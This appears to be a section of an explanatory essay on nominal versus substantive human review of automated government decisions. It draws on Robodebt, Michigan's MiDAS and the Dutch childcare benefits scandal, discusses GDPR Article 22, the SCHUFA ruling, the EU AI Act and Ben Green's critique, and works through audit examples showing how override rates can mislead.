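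The quality checks failed like the review of Amato's debt, in which an officer did not question the averaging. A checker who compares a decision with the agency's procedure will approve any decision that follows it, even if the procedure is wrong. These cancellations were happening while the Royal Commission was hearing evidence about a mismatch between law and software, so publicity alone evidently was not enough to make the agencies compare their own system with the statute.

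One improvement was that the Ombudsman's office said plainly this time that the agencies had broken the law, whereas in 2017 it had left open whether Robodebt was lawful.

### European limits on automated decisions

The European Union's main rule on human review, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since May 2018, before the later stages of the Dutch scandal. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It covers systems that apply fixed rules as well as those that use statistical models, so it would apply to a system like MiDAS or Robodebt's online platform.

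But a member state can authorise automated decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions that do not involve profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone) when this is necessary for a legal duty or a public task. A scheme that only did arithmetic on tax records might qualify. Australian social security law also allowed computer programs to make decisions, but Robodebt was still unlawful because the law did not authorise the program's calculations.

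The word "solely" raises the same difficulty as in Michigan, since an agency might escape Article 22 by having someone sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made such an escape harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

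On this reasoning, an examiner's name in the file would not necessarily have protected Michigan's agency, because examiners followed the software's logic tree. The ruling fits the Dutch risk classification model less well, because caseworkers did not see the score and often decided in the parent's favour. A parent would have to argue that selection itself was a significant effect. That argument is reasonable for new applicants, since a check could leave them without money for months.

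The EU's AI Act deals with the quality of review more directly. It treats AI that helps decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Public bodies that use such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for these systems.

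The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Dutch model learned from past cases, so it would very likely qualify. But Article 14 would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule that caseworkers applied afterwards, and it would not have applied to the CAF officials who searched for Ghanaian and Bulgarian applicants.

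The most practical European text is guidance on meaningful human intervention from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which the regulator published for consultation in March 2025. It covers the reviewer's knowledge and authority, the design of the software, the working process, including time pressure, and how managers check that the review works. An agency that followed it would have told caseworkers why an application needed checking. The guidance is weaker than a law, but it describes nominal review much better than the word "solely" does.

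### Ben Green's objection

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can make things worse. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on the subject in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm has made a mistake. In his view, the policies therefore give a false sense of security and legitimise systems that governments should not be using. He also argued that they shift the blame for bad results towards front-line staff.

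Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification before the system could start.

When critics in Australia compared automated assessments for disability support with Robodebt, Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, replied that the assessments kept a human in the loop and allowed manual changes, iTnews reported. That may be a real difference, but his answer does not show how often staff changed a plan or whether they had time to. Robodebt continued for almost three years after the department brought in more staff. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet cites figures of 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the scheme's two later versions.

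Green's claim about how well people can review automated decisions is less well supported. Experiments on deference to computers give mixed results, and in these three schemes the officers' instructions explain their conduct better than their psychology does. Better instructions could therefore make review more useful than he expects. But his conclusion does not depend on the psychology, because an agency that has told its officers to apply averaged income can misuse human review however capable those officers are.

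There are still good reasons to keep the requirement. An agency that needs an officer to look properly at each case cannot accuse 20,000 people a week without hiring thousands of officers. Officers also notice problems they were not asked to look for. Employees' reports led Michigan's director to switch off automatic fraud decisions, and Taylor had identified the central fault in Robodebt before the online system opened. The agencies would have lost these warnings if they had removed their staff entirely, although the Australian department ignored the one it received.

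The two positions are compatible if human review cannot justify an otherwise unacceptable system without evidence that the review works. Income averaging should have failed Green's test regardless of who made the final decision. A reasonable data match could pass if the agency could show that its officers catch the errors.

### Signs of substantive review

An outsider can look for such evidence without knowing what officers were thinking. The table lists five things an auditor could check, with an example of each from the three schemes.

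| Sign | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence and the reason for the flag | Whether the file held original records and the officer knew what looked wrong | Dutch caseworkers did not know why the model had selected a case |
| Time per case | Whether there was time to clear someone, not only to confirm the flag | Robodebt's letters went out far faster than officers could have reviewed the cases |
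| Authority to override without penalty | Instructions, approval rules and performance targets | Robodebt officers had to apply the average after two unanswered calls |
| Override rates | How often officers departed from the result, by type of flag | Michigan did not say how many people its staff had cleared |
| Independent re-decision | Whether a second person, starting from the evidence, reaches the same result | Michigan later reversed 44 percent of the findings its staff had handled |

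The second person should not see the earlier result, and should apply the law instead of the office's instructions. Otherwise the exercise will miss a faulty rule, as the Australian quality checks did.

Override rates are the easiest of these to collect and also to misread. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 possible overpayments in a month and its officers have 500 hours to review them, or 30 minutes each. Confirming a debt takes 20 minutes, but clearing someone takes three hours because the officer has to get records from the employer and then ask a manager for approval. The officers try to clear 60 people, which takes 180 hours, and spend about 313 hours confirming the other 940 debts. Managers approve 50 of the 60 requests, so the override rate is 5 percent.

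The same figures could come from a good system or a terrible one, though the agency might present them as proof that its flags are 95 percent accurate. In the table, everyone the officers try to clear is innocent, and the two columns differ only in how many of the 1,000 flags were wrong.

| | 60 wrong flags | 400 wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| People cleared | 50 | 50 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
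| Debts confirmed | 950 | 950 |
| Confirmed debts that are wrong | 10 (1%) | 350 (37%) |
| Wrong debts expected in a random sample of 50 | 0 or 1 | About 18 |

The override rate is the same because staffing limits it. With 500 hours, the officers could have tried to clear at most 62 people, however many were innocent. Managers also limited the rate by refusing ten correct requests, while nobody checked the 940 cases in which officers had agreed with the computer. A high override rate would not prove that review was good either, because officers could be clearing the wrong people.

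The other signs would raise doubts before anyone looked at the results. An auditor would see that clearing a person took nine times as long as confirming a debt and needed a manager's approval. If 700 of the 950 files contained no payslip or employer's record, the auditor would also know that most of the confirmed debts were based on the flag itself.

Re-deciding a random sample of 50 confirmed debts would then show which column the agency was in. At three hours a case, this would take 150 hours, about four weeks' work for one officer. Finding one wrong debt would be reassuring, but finding 18 would mean that the agency should stop collecting and change how it flags cases, because giving its officers enough time to clear all 400 people would take 1,400 hours a month, almost three times the hours it has.
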